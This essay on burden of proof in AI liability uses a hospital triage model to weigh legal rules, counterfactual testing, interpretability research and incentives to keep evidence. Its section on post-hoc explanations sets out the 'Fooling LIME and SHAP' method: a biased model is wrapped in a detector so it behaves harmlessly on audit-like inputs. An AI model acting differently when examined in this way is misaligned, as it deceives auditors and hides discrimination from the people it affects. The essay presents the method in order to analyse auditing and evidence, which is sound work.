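| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in October 2025 | Presumes that a proven fault influenced the output |
| China, Article 69 | In force since 2021 | Presumes fault when handling of personal information infringes rights and causes damage |
| GDPR, Article 82 | In force | Presumes fault when a breach of the regulation causes damage |
| Brazil's AI bill | Passed by the Senate in 2024 | Reverses the burden if the system makes proof excessively burdensome |
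| California's AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Removes a defence and leaves the burden where it was |

### Channelling claims to the developer

Legal experts cited in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) say it is unclear in the United States whether the company that built a model or the business that used it should answer for what it does. Proposals in Congress differ on who would be liable and when. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

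The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, also focuses on developers. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, a deployer would be liable if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Even then, the deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

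Concentrating on the developer makes practical sense because it can see patterns that no single deployer can. Take the model that misses 45 of every 1,000 heart attacks among women, compared with 30 among men. A hospital that treats 100 women with heart attacks a year should expect the model to miss four or five of them, compared with three at the men's rate, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. A developer with 200 such customers would have data on 20,000 women, and could compare 900 missed heart attacks with the 600 expected at the men's rate. It could also correct the model for every hospital at once.

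But a rule that lets the hospital leave the case is too generous if the hospital was at fault. Only the hospital could have known that its nurses had stopped checking low scores, or that staff had complained for months. These lapses are neither modifications nor intentional misuse. If the developer's model performed as well as anyone could expect, the patient might have no claim under that rule for an injury that ordinary care by the hospital would have prevented.

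One argument for making the deployer liable for everything is that the patient knows which hospital treated her but may never have heard of the developer. The hospital also chose its supplier, so it seems fairer for the hospital to bear the risk of the supplier's bankruptcy than for the patient to. In 2020, the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk systems. Verfassungsblog objects that this could be disproportionate for users who are not experts. Strict liability would also make the hospital pay for mistakes in the training data, and whether that is tolerable depends on how easily it can recover the money.

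### Recourse and contracts

If the hospital and the developer are both liable for the same injury, national law usually lets the one that pays seek a contribution from the other. The hospital may then have to prove something about a model that the developer built, just as the patient did. A presumption that helped the patient against the hospital does not automatically help the hospital against the developer.

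The Product Liability Directive partly addresses this problem by allowing claims from someone who has legally taken over an injured person's rights. If national law transfers the patient's claim to a hospital that has compensated her, the hospital may be able to use the directive's disclosure rules and presumptions itself.

A contract can limit how much the deployer recovers from the developer. Suppose a court orders the hospital to pay €400,000 for an injury caused entirely by bad training data, and the purchase agreement limits the developer's liability to one year's fees of €50,000. If the limit is valid, the hospital bears the other €350,000. The developer cannot use the agreement to reduce what it owes the patient under the directive, so she could have claimed the full amount from the developer. Her choice of whom to sue may therefore determine who bears most of the loss.

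The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses that can hardly test or repair a model. Another of its model bills would void such terms. The institute would also let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with each one's share depending on its contribution to the harm. The hospital would then not have to pay for harm caused by the training data, but it would still be liable for ignoring its nurses' complaints.

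An indemnity, which is a promise by the developer to cover the hospital's losses, deals only with money. The hospital also needs evidence, and it has most power to secure that before it signs. It could ask the developer to:

- keep each version of the model for as long as patients can sue, and let independent experts run it;
- hand over the logs on request if the model runs on the developer's servers;
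- pass on serious errors that other hospitals report;
- supply test results for groups such as women and older patients;
- help with evidence if a patient brings a claim.

A large hospital group can probably get many of these terms, but a clinic with two doctors may have to accept the developer's standard contract. A court that asks what access a reasonable buyer would have secured should therefore consider the buyer's size.

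### Matching the burden to the evidence

Choosing whether the deployer or the developer should bear the burden of proof is easier if the law can split it, with each party bearing it for the facts it controls.

| Disputed fact | Who can best prove it | Who should have to produce the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether staff followed the instructions and monitored the results | Hospital | Hospital |
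| Whether the cut-off score suited the hospital's patients | Hospital, if the developer explained the options | Hospital |
| How often the model misses heart attacks among women | Developer, from tests and customers' reports | Developer |
| Whether a corrected model would have rated the patient differently | Whoever kept that version and her data | The same party |
| How her injury has affected her life and income | Patient | Patient |
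| Why the model rated her as low risk | Nobody | Nobody, since her claims do not require it |

There is a case for also moving the burden of persuasion to the hospital on questions about its own conduct. If the evidence about whether it monitored the model is evenly balanced, the most likely reason is that it kept poor records when it could have kept better ones. The case is weaker on causation, because the evidence may still be evenly balanced after a careful reconstruction through no fault of the hospital's, especially if the developer has deleted the old version of the model.

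Splitting the burden may force the patient to sue two defendants that blame each other. Disclosure before the lawsuit, as in Article 3 of the withdrawn directive, would help her see which claim was worth bringing. She could also find that the hospital took proper care and that the model was as safe as anyone was entitled to expect. She would then receive no compensation, as would be the case if a careful nurse had made the same mistake without the model.

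## What a deployer can prove about a model it cannot interpret

Bathaee's objection, that a defendant would face the same black box as the claimant, is strongest if the hospital must explain why the model rated this patient as low risk. But the hospital does not need to look inside the model to prove that it took care, and it can often rerun the model to find out whether a particular lapse affected the patient.

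### Three accidents and a cooperative defendant

Even an expert with full access cannot always establish what caused an accident. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (2022), Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre worked out what an expert witness could prove about three hypothetical accidents. They assumed that the defendant would hand over its documentation, training data and logs.

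In the first accident, a robot cleaning a pedestrian street drives into a stroller in front of an advertising banner with similar colours. If the robot logs the objects it detects and the stroller is not in the log, an expert can show that detection failed. Normal-looking sensor data would also rule out jamming. But the expert may not be able to tell why detection failed. The stroller may have blended into the banner, vandals may have added stickers that interfere with the vision system, or a recent update may have made the robot ignore objects detected with lower confidence. The stroller might even have rolled into the robot because nobody had put the brake on.

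The second accident involves a delivery drone that hits a child who runs towards it as it lands. If the drone's list of obstacles does not include the child, that is evidence of fault or a defect. If the list does include the child, the expert needs the wind speed, the planned path and the speed of each rotor to reconstruct why the drone did not pull away. But some drones might use a single model that turns raw sensor data directly into rotor commands. The expert would then have no readable list to check and might find only correlations.

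In the third case, a school uses robots that help autistic children with social skills and adapt to the children they meet. In one version a robot fails to perceive a child with darker skin and hits the child, and in another a child becomes dependent on the robot. An expert could check whether the robot had perceived the first child, and whether the company operating it had followed the instructions. It would be much harder to show how months of adaptation had changed the robot's behaviour, or to rule out a mistake by a child or a supervisor.

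Fernández Llorca and colleagues conclude that the law should make proof easier for victims. But if the law did this by making the drone company rule out every other cause of the collision, the company would face the same difficulty as the child's family. It could much more easily prove that it had checked the weather, the battery and the landing site before launch.

According to the paper, defendants are also likely to rerun the scene. The robot's operator might show that the robot would have stopped in slightly different lighting. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a robot may be unsafe if a small change in light can make it overlook a stroller.

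The triage model is easier to investigate than a drone because its inputs are a few measurements and some medical history. An expert who has them does not need to reconstruct the weather during a flight.

### Proving care from records

To prove that it took reasonable care, the hospital would start with its tests of the model before adoption. It could run the model on records of past patients whose outcomes it already knows and count the heart attacks the model misses. This proves that the hospital looked for the problem and had a reason to trust the model. It proves less if the hospital tested an earlier version or left out patients like this one.

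A test can also be too small. If the model catches all 100 past heart attacks in a test, its true miss rate could still be 3%, because a model with that rate would catch all 100 about one time in 20. A small hospital may have too few cases of its own and might reasonably rely on the developer's results as well.

The hospital would also want to compare the model with its staff. One way is to run the model in the background for a few months while nurses make the decisions, and then check both against what happened to the patients. Imagine that the pooled results from many hospitals cover 10,000 heart attacks:

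| | Missed by the model | Missed by nurses |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 men | 180 (30 per 1,000) | 300 (50 per 1,000) |
| 4,000 women | 180 (45 per 1,000) | 140 (35 per 1,000) |
| All 10,000 | 360 (36 per 1,000) | 440 (44 per 1,000) |

A hospital that saw only the bottom row would have a good reason to adopt the model. The patient would point to the row above it, which shows that the model is worse than nurses for women. The hospital would then need to show what it did about this, such as having a doctor review low ratings for women with chest pain. These figures compare the model alone with nurses alone. In practice a nurse sees the score and may override it, so the hospital should measure how well nurses perform with the model.

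Monitoring records from after adoption prove that the hospital was watching for problems, but they usually undercount those problems. If the model misses 30 patients and ten of them go to another hospital or die at home, the first hospital may learn of only 20. It can find more of the missed cases by checking death records and asking nearby hospitals for their records.

Training records are the easiest evidence to produce and probably the least convincing. A signed attendance sheet proves that a nurse sat through a course about the model's limits, but not that the nurse was still checking low scores six months later. Override rates are better evidence. If nurses changed one low rating in 1,000, while doctors who reviewed a sample thought that one in 50 was too low, the nurses had probably stopped checking.

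None of these records explains the patient's rating, but as Casey argued about drivers, a court can judge care without that kind of explanation.

### Running the case again

Proof of care will not always be enough. If the hospital made a mistake, it may still want to show that the mistake made no difference to this patient. To show this, it needs the inputs from her visit, the version of the model that rated her, and the hospital's settings at the time.

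An expert would begin by feeding the saved inputs into the saved model. If the score matches the one in the log, the expert can be fairly confident that the reconstruction is right. If it does not, someone may have updated the model or altered the log. A mismatch can also occur without any such change, because some models keep an internal state. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that this can make identical inputs produce different outputs at different times. The hospital can run such a model many times and report how often each result occurs, or save the state along with the inputs.

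Once the reconstruction works, the expert can change one input at a time. Suppose the model gives scores from 0 to 100, a score of 40 or more counts as urgent, and the 54-year-old patient scored 31. Her blood pressure was low, at 96/60, but a fault in the hospital's record system stopped the reading from reaching the model, so the model used a normal value of 120/80 instead.

| Input changed | New score | Rating |
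|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | Low risk |
| Age, from 54 to 64 | 37 | Low risk |
| Blood pressure, from 120/80 to 96/60 | 46 | Urgent |
| Sex, from female to male | 42 | Urgent |

The blood pressure test shows that the model would have rated the patient as urgent if the hospital's record system had worked. If the corrected score had been 35, the hospital could have used the same test in its defence, because she would have been below the cut-off even with the right reading. Nobody needs to know why the model adds 15 points for low blood pressure to draw either conclusion.

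The result for sex is harder to interpret. Men of 54 have more heart attacks than women of the same age, so an accurate model might give them higher scores. To show a defect, the patient would need evidence that the model misses too many heart attacks among women. The test can also create an unrealistic patient, such as a man whose record includes a pregnancy. The developer probably never trained the model on anyone like that, so the score may be unreliable.

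Changing one input at a time can also miss the effects of combinations. Two changes that each add five points alone might together add 20. An expert can also test pairs, but 50 inputs make 1,225 pairs, and many more combinations of three.

Other lapses need a different kind of rerun. Suppose the record system worked, 31 was the correct score, and the hospital's mistake was never testing the model on its own patients. If experts agree that a careful hospital would have tested it and lowered the cut-off to 35, the patient would still have been rated as low risk, but at 30 she would have been rated as urgent. The experts may well disagree about the cut-off, but courts are used to deciding what a careful hospital would do.

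A flaw in the training data is harder to correct after the event. The developer could retrain the model with more women in the data, but the result may depend partly on the random numbers that start the training. If 13 of 20 retrained versions rated the patient as urgent, the court would have a probability of about 65% rather than a definite answer. That could be enough, depending on the standard of proof and who has to meet it.

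### Explanations that can mislead

A hospital under pressure to explain the rating might offer a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for the model's output afterwards. LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known methods, make many variations on a case, record how the model's output changes, and estimate how much each input contributed. The result might be a chart showing that the patient's age and pulse contributed most to her rating.

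Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that someone who builds a model can rig these charts. They started with a deliberately biased model that relied only on race or sex, and disguised it as follows:

1. They made variations on real records, much as LIME or SHAP would.
2. They trained a second model to distinguish the variations from real records.
3. They combined the two, so that the system used race or sex for records that looked real and a harmless input for those that looked like part of a test.

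"Fooling LIME and SHAP" tested whether discriminatory models could be disguised from LIME and SHAP, two tools that estimate how much each input affects a model's decision. The tests used data about 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. LIME ranked a harmless input as the most important for every test case in the first two datasets and for 91% of the loan applicants. When the disguise used one harmless input, it fooled SHAP in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset.

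The model disguised from SHAP agreed with the original biased model in only 75% to 91% of the test cases, so it discriminated slightly less consistently. The model disguised from LIME agreed with the original in every test case.

Researchers have since looked for defences. *SHLIME* (2025) proposed one, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends testing a model only on realistic data, so that it cannot treat test cases differently. But the standard tools are still easy to fool. When *Rule of Thumb* (2026) repeated attacks of this kind in ten experiments, LIME and SHAP ranked the hidden input first in at most 5% of cases, with one exception. Even then, they ranked a decoy first more often than the hidden input. The paper's own method resisted certain attacks but may not resist new ones.

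A hospital that bought its model is unlikely to have rigged it. But in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) raised a broader objection that applies even when nobody has rigged the model. They distinguished cooperative settings, where everyone wants to understand the system, from adversarial ones, where the people giving and receiving the explanation have opposing interests. A developer and its engineers can use LIME to look for bugs, but a bank that has to explain a refused loan has an incentive to choose whichever explanation is hardest to challenge.

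A deployer can choose from many explanations of the same decision. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to the same prediction about the same person and got markedly different accounts of which inputs mattered. For a common type of model trained on German loan data, they also found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each applicant, such as "you would have got the loan if you earned €10,000 more". They argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision, so nobody can check which explanation is correct.

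The team trained one model to detect breast cancer with 96% accuracy and another on the same data with the diagnoses replaced by random labels. The SHAP charts for the two models were hard to tell apart, so a plausible chart is poor evidence that a model learned anything useful. A later benchmark, *AGOP-IxG* (2026), found that no method was best in all the conditions it tested, and warned that plausible but inaccurate explanations can do harm when people use them to contest decisions.

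Bordt and colleagues recommend that an outside examiner ignore the explanations and test the model directly, which is good advice for a court too. The tests in the previous table may look like counterfactual explanations, but the lawsuit limits which input to change. If the patient alleges that the hospital failed to pass on her blood pressure, that is the input to change. The other side's expert should also be able to run the model and choose the test cases, so that the result does not depend on what the hospital or developer decided to show.

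LIME and SHAP can still be useful before trial. If a chart shows blood pressure having no influence, an expert might check whether the model ever received blood pressure readings.

### Models that people can read

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model will do. An interpretable model's calculation is itself the explanation. Slack and colleagues cite Rudin's argument that a post-hoc explanation of a black box may not be faithful to what the model computed.

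The triage model might be a simple points system. The patient gets 10 points for being over 50, 12 for chest pain and 9 for a fast pulse, which makes 31. Low blood pressure would add another 15. Anyone with the scoring sheet and her records could see that the missing blood pressure reading kept her below the cut-off of 40. The hospital could meet even a demanding burden to explain the output, but it would still have to justify the points, because a clearly written rule can be a bad one.

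The main dispute is whether interpretable models have to be less accurate. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe a "well-known trade-off", in which more accurate models are less interpretable. Rudin denied that the trade-off is inevitable, especially when the data consist of meaningful measurements such as age and blood pressure. The two positions may mostly be true of different tasks. A good points system might match a neural network on vital signs, but a neural network would probably do much better on raw heart traces or long clinical notes.

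The developer can train an opaque model and an interpretable one on the same records and compare how many heart attacks each misses. The result would help to show whether the hospital had a good reason to buy the opaque model, and the court would not have to decide which kind is more accurate in general.

Bordt and colleagues expected Rudin's approach to make manipulation harder too, but they knew of no research on interpretable models in adversarial settings. A company could still choose which inputs to include and how many points to give each, and people might not notice that a postcode was standing in for ethnic origin.

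### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study a neural network's internal workings, and in 2026 they became more optimistic about what they might find. Much of the new work concerns neurons, the small units in a network that respond to patterns in the input and influence the output. Earlier researchers had largely given up on interpreting neurons individually because one neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things.

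In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was mistaken. Counting positive and negative responses separately, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI, using weaker tools on an older model, classed about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. Cammarata calls the thesis a working hypothesis and the figures preliminary.

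Other results support the same conclusion. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gave a second AI model short descriptions of neurons. With these, the model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that would activate a neuron from random text. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used neurons to trace circuits, the connected parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour.

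*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by Anthropic research fellows, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

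That is progress, but a court would need more than readable neurons. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a language model needs to keep its predictions almost unchanged. For each token, a word or part of a word, the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about 14,000 neurons and the largest about 286,000. At the higher rate, a triage note of 300 tokens would involve about 86 million neuron activations. Many of these would have little to do with any single rating, so an expert tracing one might need far fewer, but would still have to show that the ones left out did not matter.

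Suppose the expert finds a group of neurons that respond to signs of anxiety, and that switching them off raises the patient's score from 31 to 45. This is good evidence that the model treated her chest pain partly as anxiety. The finding would be more useful if the same neurons lowered the scores of many other women, because that would point to a defect. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons help auditors discover hidden behaviours in retrained open models. Finding such a general pattern may be more realistic than fully explaining one output.

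Two leading research teams have also scaled back their aim of fully explaining models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team shifted towards more immediate safety work, including investigating why models misbehave. Such investigations resemble an expert witness's work, but Anthropic has its own models, specialist staff and plenty of computing power.

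A hospital has none of these. It may not even have a copy of the model, and the developer of a closed model may refuse to let outsiders examine its neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether the new techniques work on the labs' private designs, although at least some of the work probably carries over. If the triage model is a set of decision trees, it has no neurons to examine.

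If the hospital's system is a language model that writes out its reasoning, the hospital could offer that text as evidence, but the text is an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer.

### What the hospital has to prove

The strength of the feasibility objection therefore depends on what a rule requires the defendant to prove.

| What the defendant must prove | Example of a rule | Best evidence | Does it need the reason for the output? |
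|---|---|---|---|
| It took reasonable care | China's Article 69, for personal information | Tests, monitoring and staff records | No |
| Its lapse did not cause the harm | *Haft*, and the EU's withdrawn liability directive | A rerun with the lapse corrected | Usually not |
| The product was not defective | Article 10 of the Product Liability Directive | Error rates, including for patients like the claimant | Usually not |
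| Age or sex played no part in the decision | EU discrimination law, as Dawson reads it | An interpretable model, or many counterfactual tests | Often |
| Why the model produced this output | A rule requiring a full explanation | An interpretable model | Yes |

In the earlier example, 90 of the 140 injuries happened at careful hospitals. If the law required each hospital to explain the rating and none could, all 140 patients would win, as they would under strict liability. Suppose the law instead required proof of care, and hospitals could prove it in 80 of the 90 careful cases but also produced convincing paperwork in 5 of the 50 careless ones. Then 55 patients would win, 45 of them injured at careless hospitals and 10 at careful hospitals with poor records.

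Most careful hospitals could therefore meet a burden to prove care, but there would be two kinds of error. The ten careful hospitals that lose could have avoided it by keeping better records. The five careless ones win because the court mistook paperwork for care. A court can reduce this second kind of error by giving little weight to policies and attendance sheets, and asking instead how many heart attacks the hospital knew the model had missed and what it changed as a result.

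Causation lies between these extremes. A hospital that has kept the patient's inputs and can run the old model may be able to show that its lapse made no difference. If the supplier has deleted that version, the hospital may have only average error rates as evidence. In the earlier example, where testing would have prevented 40% of such injuries, the hospital could use those rates to meet an ordinary burden of persuasion, but not the stricter one that the withdrawn AI Liability Directive suggested. Under the stricter rule, it would pay for every injury that followed a proven lapse, including the 60% that testing would not have prevented.

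## Incentives to make systems explainable

The burden of proof can affect how much evidence exists, because a hospital decides which model to buy, and what to record about it, long before any patient sues. A hospital that expects to lose cases nobody can explain has a reason to buy a model that experts can explain, but if it expects patients to lose those cases, it has a reason to prefer an opaque one.

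### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a deployer can choose between an opaque system and an explainable one, where experts can establish why it produced a given output. Each has a 1% chance per year of causing €1 million of harm, so the expected harm from either is €10,000 a year.

Half of the accidents are the deployer's fault. With the explainable system, courts can tell which ones, so victims win 50% of cases whoever bears the burden of proof. With the opaque system, courts usually can't tell, so the burden decides most cases. Victims win 10% of cases if they bear the burden, as they ordinarily do, and 90% if the law shifts it to the deployer.

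The deployer's expected liability is the chance of harm, times €1 million, times the share of cases that victims win. The table adds a third system that is explainable but less accurate. It also adds strict liability, under which every victim wins.

| System | Expected harm per year | Liability, ordinary burden | Liability, shifted burden | Liability, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, 1% risk | €10,000 | €1,000 | €9,000 | €10,000 |
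| Explainable, 1% risk | €10,000 | €5,000 | €5,000 | €10,000 |
| Explainable, 1.5% risk | €15,000 | €7,500 | €7,500 | €15,000 |

The deployer saves €4,000 a year by choosing an opaque system under the ordinary burden of proof, or an explainable one under the shifted burden. If the explainable system costs €3,000 a year more to run, the deployer will buy it only if the burden shifts.

The third row shows how shifting the burden can increase harm. The deployer prefers the less accurate explainable system to the opaque one because it expects to pay €7,500 a year instead of €9,000. It saves €1,500, but expected harm rises by €5,000. The deployer would prefer the explainable system as long as that system's risk stayed below 1.8%. Researchers dispute whether explainable systems have to be less accurate, and the problem does not arise where they are just as accurate.

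The ordinary burden also distorts the choice, and the distortion is larger in this example. The deployer would choose an opaque system as long as its risk was below 5%, five times that of the explainable one. Strict liability removes both distortions because victims win equally often against either system, but it rewards explainability only to the extent that explainability prevents accidents.

A court might also regard buying the less accurate system as negligent. If that raised victims' success rate against the deployer from 50% to 60%, its expected liability would be €9,000, and it would gain nothing by switching.

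The distortion also depends on what the deployer has to prove. If it only has to prove that it took care, good records might mean it loses only 60% of cases involving the opaque system, costing it €6,000 a year. It would then have no reason to switch to the less accurate system at €7,500, but would still prefer an equally accurate explainable one at €5,000. Requiring deployers to explain the output pushes them much harder towards explainable systems, including ones that hurt more people.

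### The economics of the burden of proof

*Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) treats the burden of proof, meaning the burden of production, as a way to make lawsuits cheaper. In its model, both sides know what the evidence shows, and either can present it at a cost. The side with the burden presents the evidence only if it is favourable, and the other side presents nothing.

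To keep costs down, the court should place the burden of proof on the party with the lower expected cost of meeting it. The claimant's expected cost is the probability that the defendant was careless, times the claimant's cost of proving it. The defendant's expected cost is the probability that the defendant was careful, times the defendant's cost of proving that.

In an earlier example, the probability of carelessness after an accident was 36%. If proof costs both sides the same, the patient should bear the burden. But suppose she would have to spend €30,000 on experts to find out whether the hospital had monitored its model, while the hospital could produce its monitoring reports for €2,000. The expected cost of proof is then €10,800 if the burden is on her and €1,280 if it is on the hospital. This is a good argument for making the hospital prove that it monitored the model. It doesn't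 apply to the reason for her rating, which neither side can prove at any price.

Hay and Spier also find that, in their model, who bears the burden of proof does not affect how careful people are, provided that evidence costs little relative to the stakes and the law requires only precautions that are worth their cost. Careless defendants then lose and careful ones win, whoever bears the burden. They do not claim that this holds in real courts.

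An opaque system undermines the result because neither side may have the evidence. The model also treats the evidence as fixed, but a deployer can choose how much to create. In the worked example, the burden of proof matters only because the deployer can choose a system that leaves courts uncertain.

The burden's effect on care is harder to predict when evidence is incomplete. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, found that when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, putting the burden on the other party influences that conduct most. That would favour leaving the burden on the patient. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007) studied imperfect evidence that the parties may distort. It found that the ordinary "more likely than not" standard can lead to the right amount of care but also to worse outcomes, and that telling courts who bears the burden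 can help to avoid those outcomes. Both papers are about how carefully people act, and a rule that did little for care could still change how much evidence people keep.

Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, asks how strong the evidence should be before a court imposes liability. He thinks "more likely than not" is a poor guide, and compares the question to a medical decision. Whether to have surgery depends on how much surgery would help a sick patient and hurt a healthy one, as well as on the chance of disease. A court's standard of proof should likewise depend on how much harmful conduct it deters and how much useful conduct it discourages.

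In the worked example, counting errors does not show which burden is better. Suppose that the few opaque cases with clear evidence are all decided correctly. In every 100 accidents, the ordinary burden then denies compensation to 40 people who deserve it, and the shifted burden awards it to 40 who don't. Kaplow would ask how each kind of error changes behaviour. If shifting the burden prevented ten careless deployments, each doing €20,000 more harm than good, society would gain €200,000. If the shift also deterred careful deployments worth €5,000 each, it would still be worthwhile as long as it deterred fewer than 40 of them. Kaplow admits that such figures are hard to obtain.

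### Rewarding or requiring explanations

A legislature could also reward explainability directly. *Legal Liability for Unavoidable AI Harm Should Depend on Explainability* (2025) presents a formal model in which developers face less liability the more explainability they demonstrate, measured against industry benchmarks. This is meant to give them a financial reason to invest in explainability even when some harm, such as that from a chatbot's false statements, is unavoidable.

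A discount of this kind could make the accuracy problem worse. If it cut the share of cases that deployers of explainable systems lose from 50% to 30%, while deployers of opaque systems still lost 90%, a deployer would accept up to three times the opaque system's risk to get the discount. The industry would also help write the benchmarks that reduce its own liability.

*Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when the law simply requires explanations. In its model, two competing firms, such as lenders that use AI to decide who gets a loan, choose their quality and prices. A regulator decides how much they should explain. For example, a rejected applicant might learn how two, six or all eight factors affected the decision.

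Requiring some explanation often left society better off, but under some conditions a voluntary standard worked just as well. Requiring full explanations could leave both firms and customers worse off. When explanations are voluntary, one firm can offer them while its competitor does not, which helps both avoid an unsustainable price war and can also suit customers with different preferences.

Mohammadi and colleagues have doubts about full explanations even though they assume that explanations cost nothing to produce and do not reduce accuracy. But customers in their economic model choose between firms, while a patient with chest pain does not choose the hospital's triage system. Their model also covers competition but not accidents or lawsuits. It gives us reason to doubt that more explanation is always better, but we can't use it to predict what shifting the burden of proof would do.

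### Choosing not to know

An explainable system helps a claimant only if someone has kept the evidence. Under the ordinary burden of proof, a deployer could buy an explainable system, delete its logs every night and face the same €1,000 of expected liability as the owner of an opaque one. The deployer could also avoid tests that might reveal problems.

Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, found this kind of behaviour in the chemical industry. Her article *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) reports that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce, and attributes this partly to the burden of proof. To sue over a cancer, a claimant needed research showing that the product could cause it, and the manufacturer was usually best placed to do that research. Manufacturers could generally avoid liability by doing none, and any research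 they did might supply the evidence that claimants lacked.

Some courts excused manufacturers whose testing was state of the art. But a company could not be sure that its testing would qualify, and if the testing fell slightly short, claimants could use the results against the company. Wagner concluded that it was rational for companies to remain ignorant of what testing would show.

Wagner distinguished questions that science cannot answer from questions that nobody has bothered to investigate. Researchers would need six million rodents to show with 95% confidence that a chemical gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million, but a short laboratory test for warning signs is feasible. Courts made claimants responsible for both kinds of uncertainty, and Wagner wanted manufacturers to be responsible for the kind that could be avoided.

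Under the same distinction, the developer of the triage model would be held responsible for not knowing how often it rates women too low, but not for being unable to explain an individual rating.

Under Wagner's proposal, the burden would depend on how much testing the manufacturer had done:

- **No basic testing:** the court presumes that the product caused the harm. The claimant must show that the tests are missing, that she had normal or foreseeable exposure to the product, and that this might have caused her serious illness. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, even with tests it runs after she sues.
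- **Basic testing:** the claimant has to prove causation in the usual way.
- **Comprehensive testing that shows a low risk:** the manufacturer is immune, even if later research shows that the product is harmful.

For the hospital, basic testing might mean checking the model's error rates for men and women before using it. If the hospital skipped this, a court would presume that the test would have prevented the patient's injury. The hospital could try to rebut that presumption by running the test on a saved copy of the model, so it would have a reason to keep one. The immunity is harder to justify for AI than for a chemical, which stays the same after testing. A developer can update a model every month, and the hospital's patients may change too.

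Wagner also concedes that if basic tests produced worrying results, the manufacturer would have little legal reason to investigate further, because the burden of proving causation would already have returned to the claimant. She accepted this weakness for the sake of a clear rule. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), she argues that liability rules must make companies rigorously investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning. She builds on Alexandra Lahav's idea of a "knowledge remedy" to suggest how tort law could help produce the missing evidence.

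### Making ignorance cost more than bad news

Ramakrishnan thinks the problem may be worse for AI. American regulators can make car and chemical manufacturers test their products or report dangers, and he sees no comparable regime for AI developers. He accepts that a record of testing can help a developer prove that it took care. But the record can also show that the developer knew about a danger, which may lead to punitive damages as well as compensation.

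Punitive damages can cancel much of the benefit of shifting the burden. In the worked example, the deployer might need detailed test records to hold its losses to 50% of cases. If the records reveal a danger that it ignored in a quarter of the cases it loses, and the court adds €3 million in punitive damages in each of those, the average award rises from €1 million to €1.75 million. The deployer's expected liability is then €8,750 a year. Without records it would be €9,000 under the shifted burden, so keeping them saves only €250. Under the ordinary burden it would be €1,000 without records, so the deployer would clearly do better not to keep any.

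Shifting the burden therefore strengthens the incentive to test and keep records, but perhaps not enough. Courts could strengthen it further by treating a deliberate failure to test as seriously as a decision to ignore a bad result. The incentive also depends on the deployer having a realistic chance of winning. If the hospital has to explain the patient's rating and nobody can, it will lose with or without test results, and the results can only add to what it pays. If it instead has to prove that it took care, it needs the results to win.

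Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability does not solve the problem either. The claimant must still prove that the system caused the harm, so the developer still has a reason to avoid creating evidence about causation. In his example, a developer can release a powerful model by publishing its weights, the numerical settings that let anyone run it on their own computers. It can instead keep the model on its servers and offer access through an API, a connection that can log what customers do. If a criminal uses the published version in a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to show which model the criminal used.

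That could reward the riskier choice. Suppose, again with imaginary figures, that releasing the weights doubles the chance of a €100 million attack from 1% to 2%, but cuts the share of victims who can trace the attack to the model from 80% to 10%. The expected harm doubles from €1 million to €2 million, yet under strict liability the developer's expected liability falls from €800,000 to €200,000.

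Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law provides some counterweight, because a court might hold that choosing the riskier release without a good reason was itself careless. Making the developer prove that it took care would strengthen that counterweight, but the victims would still have to identify the model. Shifting the burden of proof on causation as well could go too far, because every company that had published a capable model might then have to prove that the attacker had used a different one.

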